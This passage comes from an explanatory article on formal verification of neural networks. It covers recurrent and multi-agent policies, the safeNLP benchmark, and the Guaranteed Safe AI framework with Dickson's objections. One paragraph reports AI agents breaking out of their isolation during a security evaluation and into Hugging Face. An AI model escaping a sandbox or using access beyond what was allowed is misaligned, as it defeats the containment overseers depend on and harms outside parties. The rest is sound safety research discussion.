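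Fewer verification methods handle policies with memory. For recurrent networks, Marzari and colleagues list only α,β-CROWN and one synthesis method in their table of methods. The synthesis method replaces the network's continuous memory with a small number of memory states so that a model checker can search them. The result applies to the simplified controller, which may behave differently from the original network. Marzari and colleagues mark the table's entry for transformers, the architecture behind language models, as not ready for reinforcement learning.

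Properties involving several agents can now be written down, because the competition's 2026 specification language, unlike the old one, can describe a property that involves two networks or two uses of the same network. Verifying these properties is still hard. Ten robots with four state variables each form a system with 40 variables, while the largest closed-loop tasks in the 2026 competition have 12. An engineer can instead prove each robot safe on the assumption that the others stay within certain limits, such as a maximum speed. After updating one robot's network, the engineer then has to recheck only that robot's limits, but every robot has to plan for the worst behavior that the others' limits allow.

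### Language models

The competition also includes a language benchmark, safeNLP, with 1,080 problems. A language model first turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. For each problem, the designers generate variants of a sentence and draw the smallest box around their numerical representations. The network must give the right answer everywhere in the box.

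A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and many points inside the box correspond to no sentence. The proof covers the small classifier, which can serve as a filter, but not the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot that writes the reply.

For a language model trained by reinforcement learning to use a computer, specifying what to prove is a larger problem than network size. The delivery robot's unsafe set contains the states in which two robots touch, but nobody has a comparable formula for harmful advice or fraudulent code. The language model's environment also consists of websites, other programs and people, none of which has equations of motion.

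When that model is missing, engineers often isolate the agent instead, reasoning that an agent without access to the outside world can do little damage there. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The agents were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation. A proof that they were safe within the test environment would not have covered the break-in, because it would have rested on the assumption that they could not leave.

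### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending formal guarantees to such systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee can be probabilistic:

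Pr(violation | policy, world model) ≤ p

In the delivery-robot example, the equations of motion are the world model and "never touch" is the specification. The proposal aims to extend this approach to much more capable systems in much messier surroundings.

Proponents of this approach expect AI systems to help write both the models and the proofs. A simple checker can reject a false proof no matter what produced it, which reduces the circularity of using AI to verify AI. Instead of analyzing a huge network, the verifier can examine each plan the network proposes and pass only those with a proof, as the failsafe planners do for robots. The main argument for the approach is that tests cannot rule out rare failures, or behaviour that a capable system shows only outside tests.

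Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs are about symbols, while the threats people worry about arise in the physical world. An engineer can define a collision, but proving that an AI system will not help create a dangerous pathogen would require a detailed model of biology and human behaviour, and accurate data on the starting conditions. Dickson doubts that anyone will have such a model or such data soon. A proof checker would not catch errors in the model, because it checks only whether the proof is valid.

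Supporters can answer that engineers also rely on imperfect models for bridges and aircraft, and that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The disagreement is then about whether a model can be broad enough to cover what really happens and still narrow enough that useful actions can be proved safe. For an agent that deals with people over the internet, a model that broad may leave almost no actions that can be proved safe. The proposal looks much more plausible for a power grid or a warehouse, where engineers already have models and can install monitors.

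If AI wrote the models, some of the work would also move to the people who must judge whether those models are right. Marzari and colleagues similarly argue that learned certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to build this kind of system for specific industries. The parts of the framework have advanced unevenly. In the 2026 competitions, verifiers settled most single-network problems, but closed-loop tools still handled only small systems with hand-written equations and unsafe sets.
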